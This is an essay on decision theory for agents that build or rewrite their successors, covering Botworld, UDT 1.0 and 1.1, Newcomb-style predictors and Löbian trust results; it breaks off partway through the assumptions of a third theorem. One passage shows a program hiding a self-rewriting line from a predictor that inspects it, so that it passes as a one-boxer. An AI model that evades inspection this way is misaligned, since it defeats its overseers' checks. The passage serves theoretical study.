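Soares's example of a suitable graph comes from Botworld, a simulated world that he and Fallenstein built for studying agents that modify themselves. Botworld is a grid of squares containing robots and items. The robots' computations are part of the world, so one robot can read or destroy another's program. MIRI released Botworld because standard models separate an agent from its environment, so an agent in such a model cannot understand, for example, that heat might cause errors in its memory.

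*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014), the Botworld source code without its commentary, defines what installing a program means in Botworld. A robot issues a Build command that lists the parts to use and the contents of the new robot's memory. The parts must include exactly one frame and one processor, and may include any number of memory registers. The first register contains the program.

The code also shows how an installation can fail. If another robot tries to use one of the same parts in that step, the construction does not happen. To rule this out, the parent needs to know what the other robots in the square are about to do. If the program is too large for its register, the new robot starts with that register empty and has nothing to run. The parent can rule this out by checking the program's size.

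The causal graph has a node for each square and each robot at each time step, and nodes for what happens in a square partway through a step. *Exploring Botworld*, a post on an update to the program, describes a matching change to the code, which splits each step into a phase when the robots act and a phase when they compute. Another chain of nodes follows each robot's processor from one instruction to the next.

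Soares argues that a robot with enough knowledge of the rules can prove the installation condition, both for itself at the next step and for any robot it can build. He adds that the graph suits proofs of the fallback condition. The example shows that the theorem's assumptions about the world can hold in at least one world. He does not give programs for a parent and a successor or write out the proofs about them.

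Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind, and his team tried to build self-trusting agents in Botworld with a theorem prover, a program that helps people write and check formal proofs. They used model polymorphism, which requires a proof that an action is safe for some number of further steps without fixing that number. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) had implemented this approach so that a system could rely on its own kind of reasoning several times while replacing itself. In an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar called proving a theorem about many such steps a massive undertaking. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype agent would require.

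### Who supplies the graph?

Botworld's designers wrote the laws of its world, so they can read the causal graph off the code. A parent in another environment has to get the graph some other way. Soares and Fallenstein criticise causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by intervening on such a graph, for not saying how to obtain it. An accurate description of a robot contains transistors or particles, none of which is labelled "the action", so somebody has to choose which part of the machine to treat as that node.

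This seems harmless for the robot's hand and the bills, but the intervention is harder to define if the successor spreads itself over several computers, or if the way it reaches a decision has effects of its own. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that may overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. Suppose that V needs a long search to justify the $10, and the search melts its processor. An intervention that sets the bill to the $5 leaves the search in place, so the processor still melts, even though a program that simply returned 5 would have stayed cool. A parent that wants to know the effects of thinking about the $10 has to cut the graph before the search begins, and the instruction to "set the action" doesn't specify where.

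DeepMind (2022) similarly asked how anyone knows that a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with marked decisions and rewards, is an accurate model. Its paper *Discovering Agents* proposes inferring the graph from experiments. In one example, the experimenter changes how a mouse's environment works, with the mouse aware of the change, and uses the resulting data to find the arrows. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition S5 is not an agent, since it would take the $5 even if the bill were worthless.

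An experimenter can test the arrow from the bill to U by pushing the robot's hand to the $10 and seeing what the parent gains. The result is good evidence for the value do(bill := 10) gives, if that value is read as a forecast of what happens when someone pushes the hand. But S5 returns 5 in every such experiment, so the data can't establish what else would be true if S5 returned 10.

### Cutting one node and leaving its copy

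The distinction doesn't affect how much money the parent gets if only one robot runs the program. Suppose instead that the parent puts the same program into two robots. The robots face two boxes, one containing $5 and the other $10, and a box opens only if both robots pull its handle. If both run S5, they open the $5 box.

The parent tests whether the first robot chose well by setting that robot's action to the $10 handle. The second robot still pulls the $5 handle, so neither box opens and U is 0. By this standard, S5 made the best choice available, even though the parent would have received $10 if both robots had run S10.

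The intervention has produced a world in which one program, given the same input, returns two different results. Each robot's node has a consistent equation, but the two nodes can't both be reports of what that program returns. Soares and Fallenstein make the same criticism with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

| First player's payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
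|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Suppose both players run the same deterministic program. Intervening on the first player's action leaves the second with some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting looks better for every p. But the two programs always make the same choice, so the only possible payoffs are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

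The boxes also allow the Löb argument against P2 to apply again. If both robots run a program like V whose fallback is the $10 handle, each robot pulls the $5 handle only if its program proves φ, the statement that setting that robot to the $5 handle is worth at least as much as setting it to the $10 handle.

```
1.  Suppose φ has a proof that the program's search will find.
2.  The program then returns the $5 handle.
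3.  The other robot runs the same program, so it pulls the $5 handle.
4.  Setting this robot to the $5 handle gives 5.
    Setting it to the $10 handle gives 0.
5.  φ is true.
```

As with P2, φ therefore has a proof, and if the search is long enough, both robots take the $5 instead of the $10. No step relies on a vacuous conditional. The value 0 is a correct forecast of what would happen if someone forced one robot's action, but it shouldn't be used to choose what both robots should do.

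This example doesn't contradict Soares's theorem. If the parent's fallback is worth 4, the fallback condition requires that setting the first robot to the $10 handle be worth at least 4. It is worth 0 because the other robot pulls the $5 handle, so the program fails the condition and isn't approved. The theorem guarantees that an approved successor is at least as good as the parent's fallback, but not that V's separate choices are good.

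Cutting one node is justified when someone really can change that node alone. Soares and Fallenstein note that if someone can change one player's code after the copying, that player should be reprogrammed to defect, since the other won't change with it. Likewise, a parent that can reach only the first of two robots running S5 would gain nothing by switching it to S10. But the output of S5 is a mathematical fact that both robots depend on, so no one can change it for only one of them.

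Soares and Fallenstein suggest a graph with a node for the program's output and arrows from it to every robot that runs the program. Setting this node to the $10 handle makes both robots choose that handle, so U is 10. They stress that nobody has a general method for drawing such a graph. If one robot runs "return 5" and the other runs "return 10 − 5", the graph should presumably connect them, but recognising equivalent programs is much harder when they are long, obscure or in different languages.

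Partial copies are even harder to model. Suppose that the second robot does what the first one's program prescribes 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The $10 handle is then worth $8 and the $5 handle $4, and the graph needs a random node as well as the program node to give those values. Other programs may be correlated with this one without referring to it, perhaps because they rely on a rough model of it. A theory would have to determine how each of these programs changes when the output node changes. It would also have to specify which laws of logic fail when we suppose that a program returns something it does not, and Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that this question is even meaningful.

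The parent can avoid the question here by intervening on its own node, A. Both robots' programs are effects of A, so do(A := install S10) changes both robots and gives 10. No program has to act against its code, as long as nothing else in the graph depends on the parent's code.

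## Choosing the successor's whole policy

Intervening on the parent's own node gave the right value for the two boxes because a change in what the parent installs affects every robot that runs the program. The robots act differently only because they have different code. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor generalizes this into a rule she calls policy-dependent source code. An agent's code depends on its entire policy, so supposing that the agent acted differently means also supposing that it had different code.

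### Different behaviour, different code

The rule is strange for an agent that finds itself running some program. Taylor's robot reads its code before it acts, yet on her account what it reads depends on what it would do afterward. Taylor accepts that this gives up the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its past actions, and that this makes analysis harder.

When a parent writes the program, the dependence runs in the ordinary causal order:

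```
parent settles on a policy  →  parent writes code for it
                            →  successor reads its code  →  successor acts
```

For the bills, the question about S5 taking the $10 becomes a question about the parent writing S10, and the answer is $10.

The rule also makes spurious proofs harmless. These proofs start from the fact that S5 returns 5, but a successor that accepts the rule doesn't expect to be running S5 in the case where it takes the $10. S5 still returns 5 in that case, but this doesn't affect what the successor does. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

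A policy also says what the successor does on observations it never receives, but this doesn't require impossible suppositions. Abram Demski objects in the discussion under the essay that treating an agent as a function of its observations already assumes facts about what it would have done. Taylor replies that these are ordinary logical facts. If the lamp shows green, the parent can still run V on red and see that it takes the $5. This supposes a different input but doesn't contradict the code, as supposing that V takes the $5 on green would.

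Demski mainly objects that the proposal just moves the contradiction. If the code had been different, the programmers must have typed something different, which may conflict with what we know about them. Taylor agrees that different code implies earlier differences, but she expects these to trace back to different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics, none of which is logically impossible.

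Demski then asks what those other worlds would look like. Suppose a robot has faced two paths many times and the left one has always paid $10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world in which its code goes right despite that history. The most plausible world of that kind might be very unlike ours, perhaps one in which this choice is rare and the right path pays $100. The robot would then go right for no good reason.

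Demski makes this more precise with programs that go left except on occasional scheduled turns. If 10% of the worlds that produce such programs happen to be far richer than the real one, one of the first ten or so schedules probably looks very attractive, so the robot might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admits he is "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

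Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals require imagining something even stranger, a program that maximizes a given utility function but goes right when left obviously scores higher. It is easier to imagine that the program maximizes something else or isn't a maximizer at all. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to fail because of his objection.

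The objection has much less force against a parent that writes its successor's code. The parent knows that the code would be different because it would have typed something different, which gives it no new information about the reward on each path. One reader suggested keeping the world the same and replacing A with a program that is identical except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her idea, but warns that inserting a special case into the code can be a "stupid" way to produce the other action, and that a variant of Troll Bridge could penalize it. The parent can change the successor's behaviour in many ways, and the results may differ in an environment that examines the code.

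### A predictor that reads the program

Newcomb's problem is a case where the environment does examine the code. Let the parent choose between two programs:

```
One():   take only the closed box
Two():   take both boxes
```

The boxes and payoffs are the same as before, but this predictor reads the program after the parent installs it and then fills the closed box or leaves it empty.

| What the parent supposes | Closed box holds | Robot takes | Total |
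|---|---|---|---|
| It installs One | $1,000,000 | closed box | $1,000,000 |
| It installs Two | nothing | both boxes | $1,000 |
| It installs One, then do(action := take both) | $1,000,000 | both boxes | $1,001,000 |

The intervention in the last row cuts the arrow from the program to the robot's hand but leaves the one from the program to the prediction. The $1,001,000 is what the parent would collect if someone grabbed the robot's arm at the last moment. No program the parent can install earns that much, because the predictor reads the program and leaves the closed box empty if the program takes both boxes.

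A parent that audits One by this test concludes that One wastes $1,000. But if the parent, before the predictor arrives, patches One to take both boxes, the result is another version of Two, and the patch costs $999,000. Taylor's rule gives the answer that matches the parent's options. If the successor had taken both boxes, it would have had code like Two's, the predictor would have read that code, and the total would have been $1,000.

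A parent can get $1,001,000 if it can swap the programs after the predictor has read One. A predictor could prevent this by also reading the parent's code and leaving the box empty if the parent plans a swap. The parent is then in the same position as the successor was, because the predictor has already used the parent's code to decide what goes in the box.

### Choosing responses one at a time

One and Two each make a single choice. When there are several possible observations, the parent has to choose a response to each, either one at a time or all at once. Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory in 2009, began with the first method and replaced it with the second in 2010. People now call the two versions UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1.

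```
UDT 1.0   on observing o:        return the action a with the highest
                                 E[U | my policy gives a on o]

UDT 1.1   before any observing:  find the policy f with the highest
                                 E[U | my policy is f]
          on observing o:        return f(o)
```

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) compares two versions of the theory. Both calculate the expected value E from the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything, which is what "updateless" means, and both use a function M that gives the probability of every way the world might run. In the first version, the agent supposes one possible response to the observation it received, and M takes the observation and the response as inputs. In the second, the agent supposes a complete mapping from observations to responses, and M takes that mapping instead, so the agent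 can finish the calculation before it receives any input.

Dai had assumed that the first method would produce the second as a by-product, because it accounts for the logical correlations between different runs of the same program. He says at the start of *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* that he had found an apparent counterexample.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the fault with two buttons. A robot presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again. Each time, someone tells it whether this is the first or the second press. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each.

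Let q be the probability that the robot assigns to green at the other press. UDT 1.0 compares two numbers:

```
press green now:   10 · q
press red now:      5 · (1 − q)

green is better when  10q > 5 − 5q,  that is, when  q > 1/3
```

If q is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4, so the robot presses red. It reasons the same way at the other press and ends up with $5. Its pessimism about itself was correct, so experience would give it no reason to change.

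The logical correlation doesn't help because the two presses follow different observations. The program may return one colour on "first" and another on "second", so choosing green on one doesn't determine the colour on the other. If nobody told the robot which press it was making, its program would have to return the same colour both times. UDT 1.0 would then compare 10 with 5 and press green.

UDT 1.1 compares four policies instead:

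| On "first" | On "second" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| green | green | $10 |
| green | red | $0 |
| red | green | $0 |
| red | red | $5 |

It picks the first row without using q, because each supposition fixes both presses. Likewise, a parent that writes its successor's whole table doesn't need to forecast what the successor will do at the other press, because the parent is choosing that too.

The table also shows that a parent who reviews an existing program one response at a time can miss a better program. Suppose the successor presses red both times. The parent checks the first response with the second held fixed, and finds that changing it would reduce the payoff from $5 to nothing. The second response passes for the same reason. Each response is right given the other, but the program earns only half of what it could.

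*UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, the first post in a series on making the theory computable, describes this as a game whose players are versions of the agent that receive different observations but want the same thing. Even so, the game can have a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own move, that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium, and pressing red twice is an example.

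### Paying for outcomes the successor never sees

Whole-policy choice and updatelessness are separate features, and Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem requires only updatelessness. In this problem, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the robot for $10. On tails, it reads the robot's program and pays the robot $100 if the program would have handed over the $10 on heads.

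```
pay when asked:      ½ · (−10)  +  ½ · 100   =  45
refuse when asked:   ½ · 0      +  ½ · 0     =   0
```

A parent that writes the program before the toss should make it pay. If the choice is judged after the coin has landed on heads, paying just loses $10. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both pay, because both use the odds from before the toss and only one of the possible observations requires a choice.

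An updateless successor can still use evidence. UDT 1.1 does so exactly when the predictor's reasoning also uses that evidence. Demski and colleagues change the problem so that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the robot first sees several practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the program would do after those same tosses, the best policy estimates the bias from them and pays only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the robot might have seen, the best policy pays whatever the robot saw, because the coin is fair on average.

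A policy can also change which observations arrive. *UDT1.01* gives the example of XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending $100. Suppose the parent's robot handles the post.

| Policy | When the letter comes | Expected cost |
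|---|---|---|
| Send $100 | when there are no termites, 99% of the time | 0.99 · 100 + 0.01 · 10,000 = $199 |
| Send nothing | when there are termites, 1% of the time | 0.01 · 10,000 = $100 |

Sending the money makes the letter evidence that the house has no termites, but it doesn't remove any. It only makes the letter come 99 times as often. Soares's tiling proof can't account for this effect, because it gave red and green the same probabilities whether V followed its own choices or its fallback. That was correct for a lamp but would be wrong for a letter whose sender had read the program.

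### Why the best policy needs no rewriting

A successor may be able to rewrite itself, so the parent also wants to know whether the policy it chose will last. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another, or itself at a different time, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent given the chance. Demski and colleagues also prove a short theorem about UDT 1.1, but stating it requires some definitions.

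Some of the actions that a policy π may prescribe are self-modifying. For each such action a, let mod(a) be the list of responses that a forces, where each response is a pair of an observation and an action. Let â be an action that looks the same as a from outside but modifies nothing. For example, if a is a robot resoldering its own circuits, â is the robot convincingly pretending to solder them.

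One can then remove self-modification from a policy step by step. Replace a with â, and write the responses in mod(a) directly into the policy. Repeat until no self-modifying action is left. The result is the effective policy, eff(π), which behaves outwardly as π does. For example, let a robot have a soldering iron in the morning and face the two bills in the afternoon:

```
                      morning               afternoon
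π                     solder                take the $5
mod(solder)                                 take the $10
eff(π)                pretend to solder     take the $10
```

The $5 in the first line never matters, because the soldering overwrites it.

The theorem assumes that the world is fair to policies. Demski and colleagues think it is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk elsewhere, and unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. Their assumption makes this precise:

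```
Policy Fairness:   if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂),
                   then E[U | my policy is π₁] = E[U | my policy is π₂]

Theorem 1:         under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer
                   any self-modifying policy

Proof:             let π be self-modifying
                   eff(π) modifies nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π)
                   by fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected value
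                   so π cannot beat every policy that modifies nothing
```

In the example, soldering leads to the $10, and so does the policy of pretending to solder and then taking the $10. The robot therefore gains nothing by actually soldering. The theorem allows ties, so it doesn't imply that the robot will leave its circuits alone.

The result depends mostly on the fairness assumption, which a careless predictor can violate. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks up the program's response to the boxes but overlooks a line that rewrites this response after the boxes are filled. The predictor mistakes a program with such a line for One, and the program then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A program that openly takes both boxes has the same effective policy but gets only $1,000, so a UDT 1.1 agent that knew about the oversight would strictly prefer to modify itself.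 A predictor that worked out the effective policy would satisfy the assumption.

The definitions also require every self-modification to succeed with certainty, and they exclude sets of modifications that overwrite each other endlessly or whose result depends on their order. Soares's version was less strict about success, since it included terms for a failed installation.

Demski and colleagues call Theorem 1 "not very satisfying". A single calculation chooses every response, so no part of the agent has to judge another part whose choices it doesn't already know. The theorem is therefore better read as a statement about the policy than about trust. If the parent has found the best policy and rewards depend only on effective behaviour, no rewriting can improve on that policy by the standard the parent used. Demski and colleagues go on to prove a theorem for UDT 1.0 in which one part of the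 agent does have to judge another without already knowing its choices.

### What whole-policy choice costs

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are 2^100 policies, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A parent that evaluated a billion policies every second would need about 40 trillion years to evaluate them all. A parent that chose each response separately would need only 200 evaluations.

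Choosing a policy is harder when the successor acts repeatedly, because the policy must specify an action for each history of observations. *UDT1.01* notes that the number of histories is exponential in the number of steps, and the number of policies is exponential in the number of histories. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, seven steps give 127 points at which the successor must act, and therefore 2^127 policies.

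In ordinary problems, the parent can find the best policy one case at a time. If the lamp had 100 colours and the payoff on each depended only on the bill taken on that colour, the parent could choose the best bill for each colour separately. According to Demski and colleagues, this works only if a supposition about one response has negligible effect on the value of the other cases and on how likely each case is. The example with two buttons fails the first requirement, and the example with the letter fails the second.

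No shortcut for choosing a policy works in general. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* points out that for any policy there is a perverse environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every other. In such an environment, a single wrong response anywhere in the table spoils the result, so the parent can't use partial success to guide its search. The post attributes the theory's lack of progress to people allowing all such environments at once, and argues that further progress depends on restricting them.

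Before the successor has observed anything, the parent also needs a prior that assigns a probability to everything that might happen under each policy. Specifying an arbitrary environment that responds to policies takes a number for each combination of history, policy and next observation. The post objects that UDT 1.1 still needs all this information, which the problem statement supplies "with no explanation of where it comes from". The rules of the two-button problem provide it, but a parent sending a robot somewhere unfamiliar has no such rules, so it has to guess, and the successor will be bound by that initial guess.

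A further difficulty concerns the parent's own choice. Suppose that it works like this:

```
P4():   for each policy f:   work out U if the successor follows f
        install a program that follows the f with the highest U
```

P4, like P, the parent that ran S5 and S10, is deterministic but avoids vacuous conditionals, because it doesn't reason about its own choice and has a function that takes the policy as an input. If P4 searched for proofs as P2 did, the Löb argument would apply to policies just as it did to programs.

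The definitions of UDT don't specify this function. McAllister notes that Dai doesn't explain precisely how the function M works. M has to give the probability of each history of the world "if" the algorithm implements f, for every f, although the algorithm implements only one. Demski and colleagues use conditional expectations instead. They remark that an agent can suppose "my policy is f" without contradiction if it doesn't yet know the details of its own policy. If the agent does know them, the other policies have probability zero, and conditioning on them again means dividing by zero.

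Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, handle this by requiring the agent's model of the world to give every action a positive probability. They accept that the model doesn't match reality, since the agent's policy is deterministic.

Choosing the successor's whole policy moves the impossible supposition from the successor to the parent. This helps unless a predictor has read the parent's code.

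### Do acts and policies answer different questions?

In counterfactual mugging, the verdict before the coin landed differed from the verdict afterwards. One could say that both are correct, because the first is about which policy is best, judged from the start, and the second is about which act is best, given what the agent now knows. Demski attributes views of this kind to the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and William MacAskill.

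Formal work by Everitt and colleagues seems to fit this view. They extend evidential and causal decision theory to agents that act repeatedly. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence about the world. They find two natural ways to extend it, because the agent can treat either its next action or its entire policy as the evidence. They find only one for causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by intervention. An intervention isn't evidence about hidden facts, so it matters less whether the agent considers its next action or its entire policy.

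The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates how much choosing a policy can differ from making the choice at hand. He discusses functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of UDT due to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent can see a million dollars in one box, and taking both would add $1,000. But an FDT agent considers what would have happened if FDT recommended taking both. Every FDT agent in history would then take both, the predictor would probably have foreseen it, and the million wouldn't be there. Schwarz stresses that the agent knows the million is there, and that this is irrelevant according to FDT. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares intend the supposition that FDT recommends taking both to be impossible.

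*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts the recommendations but denies that they belong to decision theory. It attributes them to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. On this account, the robot that hands over $10 is following the plan its parent made rather than choosing the best act.

Demski rejects the division into two questions. He thinks a decision problem should let us plug in a decision procedure and see how it performs. The problem must therefore specify what happens for each procedure, including what the procedure observes, so that we can compare average earnings. A single moment with a fixed set of beliefs doesn't specify this, and it may describe a situation that the agent being judged could never be in.

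An example from Everitt and colleagues shows how this can happen. A parasite makes people fond of cats, so those who pet a kitten are more likely to be infected, although petting doesn't cause infection. Causal decision theory recommends petting. But an agent that knows it follows this theory will pet the kitten whether or not the agent is infected, so its petting is no evidence of infection, and the statistics in the story can't be true of such agents. The transparent boxes are different, because we can run any program on "I see a full box" and "I see an empty box" and work out what the predictor does.

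Demski also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't put those decisions in conflict. A robot has such a conflict if its program pays on heads but its later self cancels the payment.

He concedes that his preferred test, under which the beliefs given to the agent must match what really happens, comes in more than one version, and that one version favours agents that update on what they see. He also concedes that UDT has a real disadvantage, because it needs a prior that the decision problem doesn't supply. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's present beliefs, and causal decision theory needs only those beliefs and causal information.

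Part of this dispute disappears when the parent makes the choice. A parent that writes the program before the coin lands is choosing a policy. Even if it considers only the causal effects of its act, it should make the robot pay, since installing that program causes an average gain of $45. The same parent should install One if the predictor will read the program later. The theories disagree about what the parent should install only if the predictor based its decision on the parent's own code before the parent chose. The contents of the closed box are then fixed, so a causal parent installs Two to collect the extra $1,000, while an updateless parent installs One.

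### Successors that learn their own policy

A parent that can't list the policies might install a learning program to find a good policy. Whether this works depends on what the program learns to value. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments whose rewards depend directly on the learner's policy as well as on the action it takes. In one example, a self-driving car's careful driving may look good in a trial where other drivers don't know how the car will behave that day. Once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of the cars, and careful driving becomes slower.

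The learners in the paper are value-based. They keep an estimate of the reward for each action, update it from experience, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes only the closed box, and fills that box with probability p. The closed box holds 10 units of reward when filled, and the open box always holds 5.

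```
take the closed box:        10p
take both boxes:            10p + 5

average for the policy:     p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5)  =  5 + 5p
```

For every p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, but the average for the whole policy rises from 5 to 10 as p increases.

Suppose the learner takes only the closed box 99% of the time and explores with the remaining 1%. It records 9.9 for the closed box and 14.9 for both, so it switches to taking both boxes 99% of the time. It then records 0.1 for the closed box and 5.1 for both, and keeps that policy. Its average payoff has fallen from 9.95 to 5.05, even though it always judged each action correctly under the policy it was following. Its estimates correspond to the intervention on One's hand, which holds the prediction fixed.

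Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal, given that the agent follows this policy. If a value-based learner comes to choose the action with the highest estimated value, its estimates become accurate, and its policy converges, then it converges to a ratifiable policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can settle on taking only the closed box, but only because it no longer finds out what taking both would earn.

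Ratifiable policies needn't be bad. The paper includes a coordination game with payoffs in the same proportions as those for the two buttons, in which the learner plays against an opponent that draws its moves from the learner's own policy. Three policies are ratifiable: always choose the better option, always choose the worse one, or choose the better one with probability 1/3, the probability at which UDT 1.0 was indifferent between green and red. The theorem therefore allows a learner to settle on either the better outcome or the equivalent of pressing red forever.

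Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will be in, and the best policy is to choose each with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimate except when it explores at random, can't settle on that policy because it always favours one city. A softmax learner, which favours actions with higher estimates more strongly over time, can mix the two. In simulations of an asymmetric version, it reliably found the best policy if that preference strengthened slowly enough. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where a softmax learner almost surely never settles, because it drifts away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it comes close.

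Bell and colleagues contrast these programs with learners that assign values directly to policies. In earlier work, such learners usually settled on the best of the policies considered. In Newcomb's problem, a learner of this kind would compare values of 5 and 10 and choose the closed box. A related approach trains a program to predict the expected reward of any policy it is given. This avoids the failure in principle, but Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the approach is practical.

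## Judging a successor before its actions are known

A parent often has the successor's code without having worked out what the code will do. An extreme case is D(10^100), whose choice depends on a digit of √2 that no known method can compute. The parent hasn't ruled out either bill, so it can give both a positive probability, and it can then condition on either one, which a parent that had run S5 could not do:

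```
E[U | takes b]  =  sum over u of   u · P(takes b and U = u) / P(takes b)
```

The division is defined as long as P(takes b) is above zero. The parent doesn't need a causal graph, and it can suppose that D(10^100) takes the $10 without contradicting anything it has deduced.

This works because "the bill that D(10^100) takes" is a description, which the parent can use without knowing which bill it picks out, whereas "the $10" is a name. The parent can treat whether the two refer to the same bill as an ordinary uncertain question. Demski and colleagues show the difference with special quotation marks, which they compare to placeholders in the programming language Python. A program that prints "Hello, {username}" replaces the description in braces with the actual name. The distinction matters later because a parent can value a description and the thing it describes differently.

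### How a small probability decides the comparison

A positive probability makes the conditional expectation well defined, but the resulting value can still be a bad guide. Suppose the parent has read part of a successor's code, is nearly sure that it takes the $5, and has these beliefs:

```
takes the $5,   U = 5       0.98
takes the $10,  U = 0       0.018
takes the $10,  U = 10      0.002

E[U | takes the $10]  =  (0.018 · 0  +  0.002 · 10) / 0.02  =  1
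```

The parent values the $10 at 1, which is below 5, so it concludes that a successor that takes the $5 has chosen well. If the successor has the same beliefs and acts on them, it takes the $5. The parent had given this a probability of 98%, so its beliefs seem accurate.

A parent certain that U equals the bill taken would give the middle line a probability of zero and value taking the $10 at 10. The problem therefore arises only if the parent has some doubt about the consequences. Suppose the parent thinks that the robot would take the $10 only if it malfunctioned, and that a malfunctioning robot usually drops the bill. Someone who hears that the robot took the $10 should then expect about $1. But this forecast is about faulty robots, so the parent can't use it to judge what a working robot would gain by taking the $10.

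The $10 looks worse than the $5 whenever more than half of its probability goes with U = 0. As the parent becomes more certain that the successor takes the $5, the amount of probability that decides the comparison shrinks:

| Probability that the successor takes the $10 | Probability of "$10 and U = 0" above which the $5 looks better | Change in the value of the $10 if 0.001 moves from U = 0 to U = 10 |
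|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | $0.50 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $5 |

In the last row, an error of one part in a thousand can change the value of the $10 by $5. Sequences of actions quickly reach such small probabilities. If each of 20 actions has a probability of one half, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million, and the parent has to divide by that number to value it. Random exploration would keep the probabilities from getting too small, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. Without exploration, conditioning becomes less reliable as the parent learns more about what the successor will do, and once the parent is certain, valuing any other action again requires dividing by zero.

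### Trust without prediction

A parent that computed all of its successor's actions in advance would have done the successor's work itself. Demski and colleagues therefore adopt what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a result about trust must allow for a parent that can't predict what its successor will do and has to rely on more general properties of it. Similarly, one can trust a chess program to win without knowing its moves. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling, treats the principle as a crucial requirement.

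The parent of T, the successor that faced an endless supply of envelopes, tried this kind of trust, but the Löbian obstacle prevented it. The issue did not arise in Theorem 1 because UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one calculation. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it has to evaluate its current response while uncertain about the others.

Demski and colleagues first prove a theorem about UDT 1.0 that assumes Policy Fairness and one further condition:

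```
Policy Coordination:   if a policy f is worth at least as much
                       as the agent's actual policy, then on every
                       observation o, the response f(o) is worth at least
                       as much as the agent's actual response
```

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it strictly preferred one on some observation. The effective version of its policy behaves the same way outwardly, so the two policies have the same value by fairness. By coordination, each response in the effective policy is then worth at least as much as the agent's actual response. The effective policy does not self-modify on this observation, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for the self-modifying action.

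The two-button example violates the coordination condition when q is 0.2, because pressing green twice is the better policy but the robot values red above green at each press. The theorem correctly excludes this case, because the robot would gain from rewiring itself to press green.

Demski and colleagues are still dissatisfied with the theorem because it relies too heavily on its second assumption, that the agent considers its own decisions good. The agent trusts itself because of this assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They want the agent to infer that its decisions are good from a description of how it decides.

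### Theorem 3

Their third theorem gives the agent such an argument. The robot from the earlier example can use a soldering iron in the morning and faces the two bills in the afternoon. Let m be a morning action that modifies the robot, and m̂ the matching pretence, which looks the same from outside but changes nothing. All expectations below use the robot's beliefs from before it observed anything.

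```
now(x)        =  E[U | the morning action is x]
later(y)      =  E[U | the afternoon action is y]
joint(x, y)   =  E[U | the morning action is x, the afternoon action is y]

N   =  the morning actions that modify nothing
J   =  the afternoon action in the best pair (x, y), with x from N
L   =  the afternoon action y with the highest later(y)
```

J and L are descriptions. The robot knows how to find the actions they describe, but it may not have done the calculation. The theorem makes five assumptions:

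- **Limited Self-Modification:** m forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and the forced response modifies nothing further. In symbols, mod(m) contains only the pair (afternoon, b), and b is not self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** Forcing b is worth the same as pretending to force it and then choosing b anyway. In symbols, now(m) = joint(m̂, b).
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** The robot expects at least as much from a plan that leaves the afternoon to "whatever is in the best pair" as from the best pair named explicitly. (The argmax of a calculation is the option with the highest value.) In symbols, the maximum over x in N of E[U | morning x, afternoon J] is at least the maximum of joint(x, y) over x in N and all y.
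- **Action Coordination:** The robot is certain that the afternoon action that scores best on its own is also the one in the best pair. In symbols, P(L = J) = 1.
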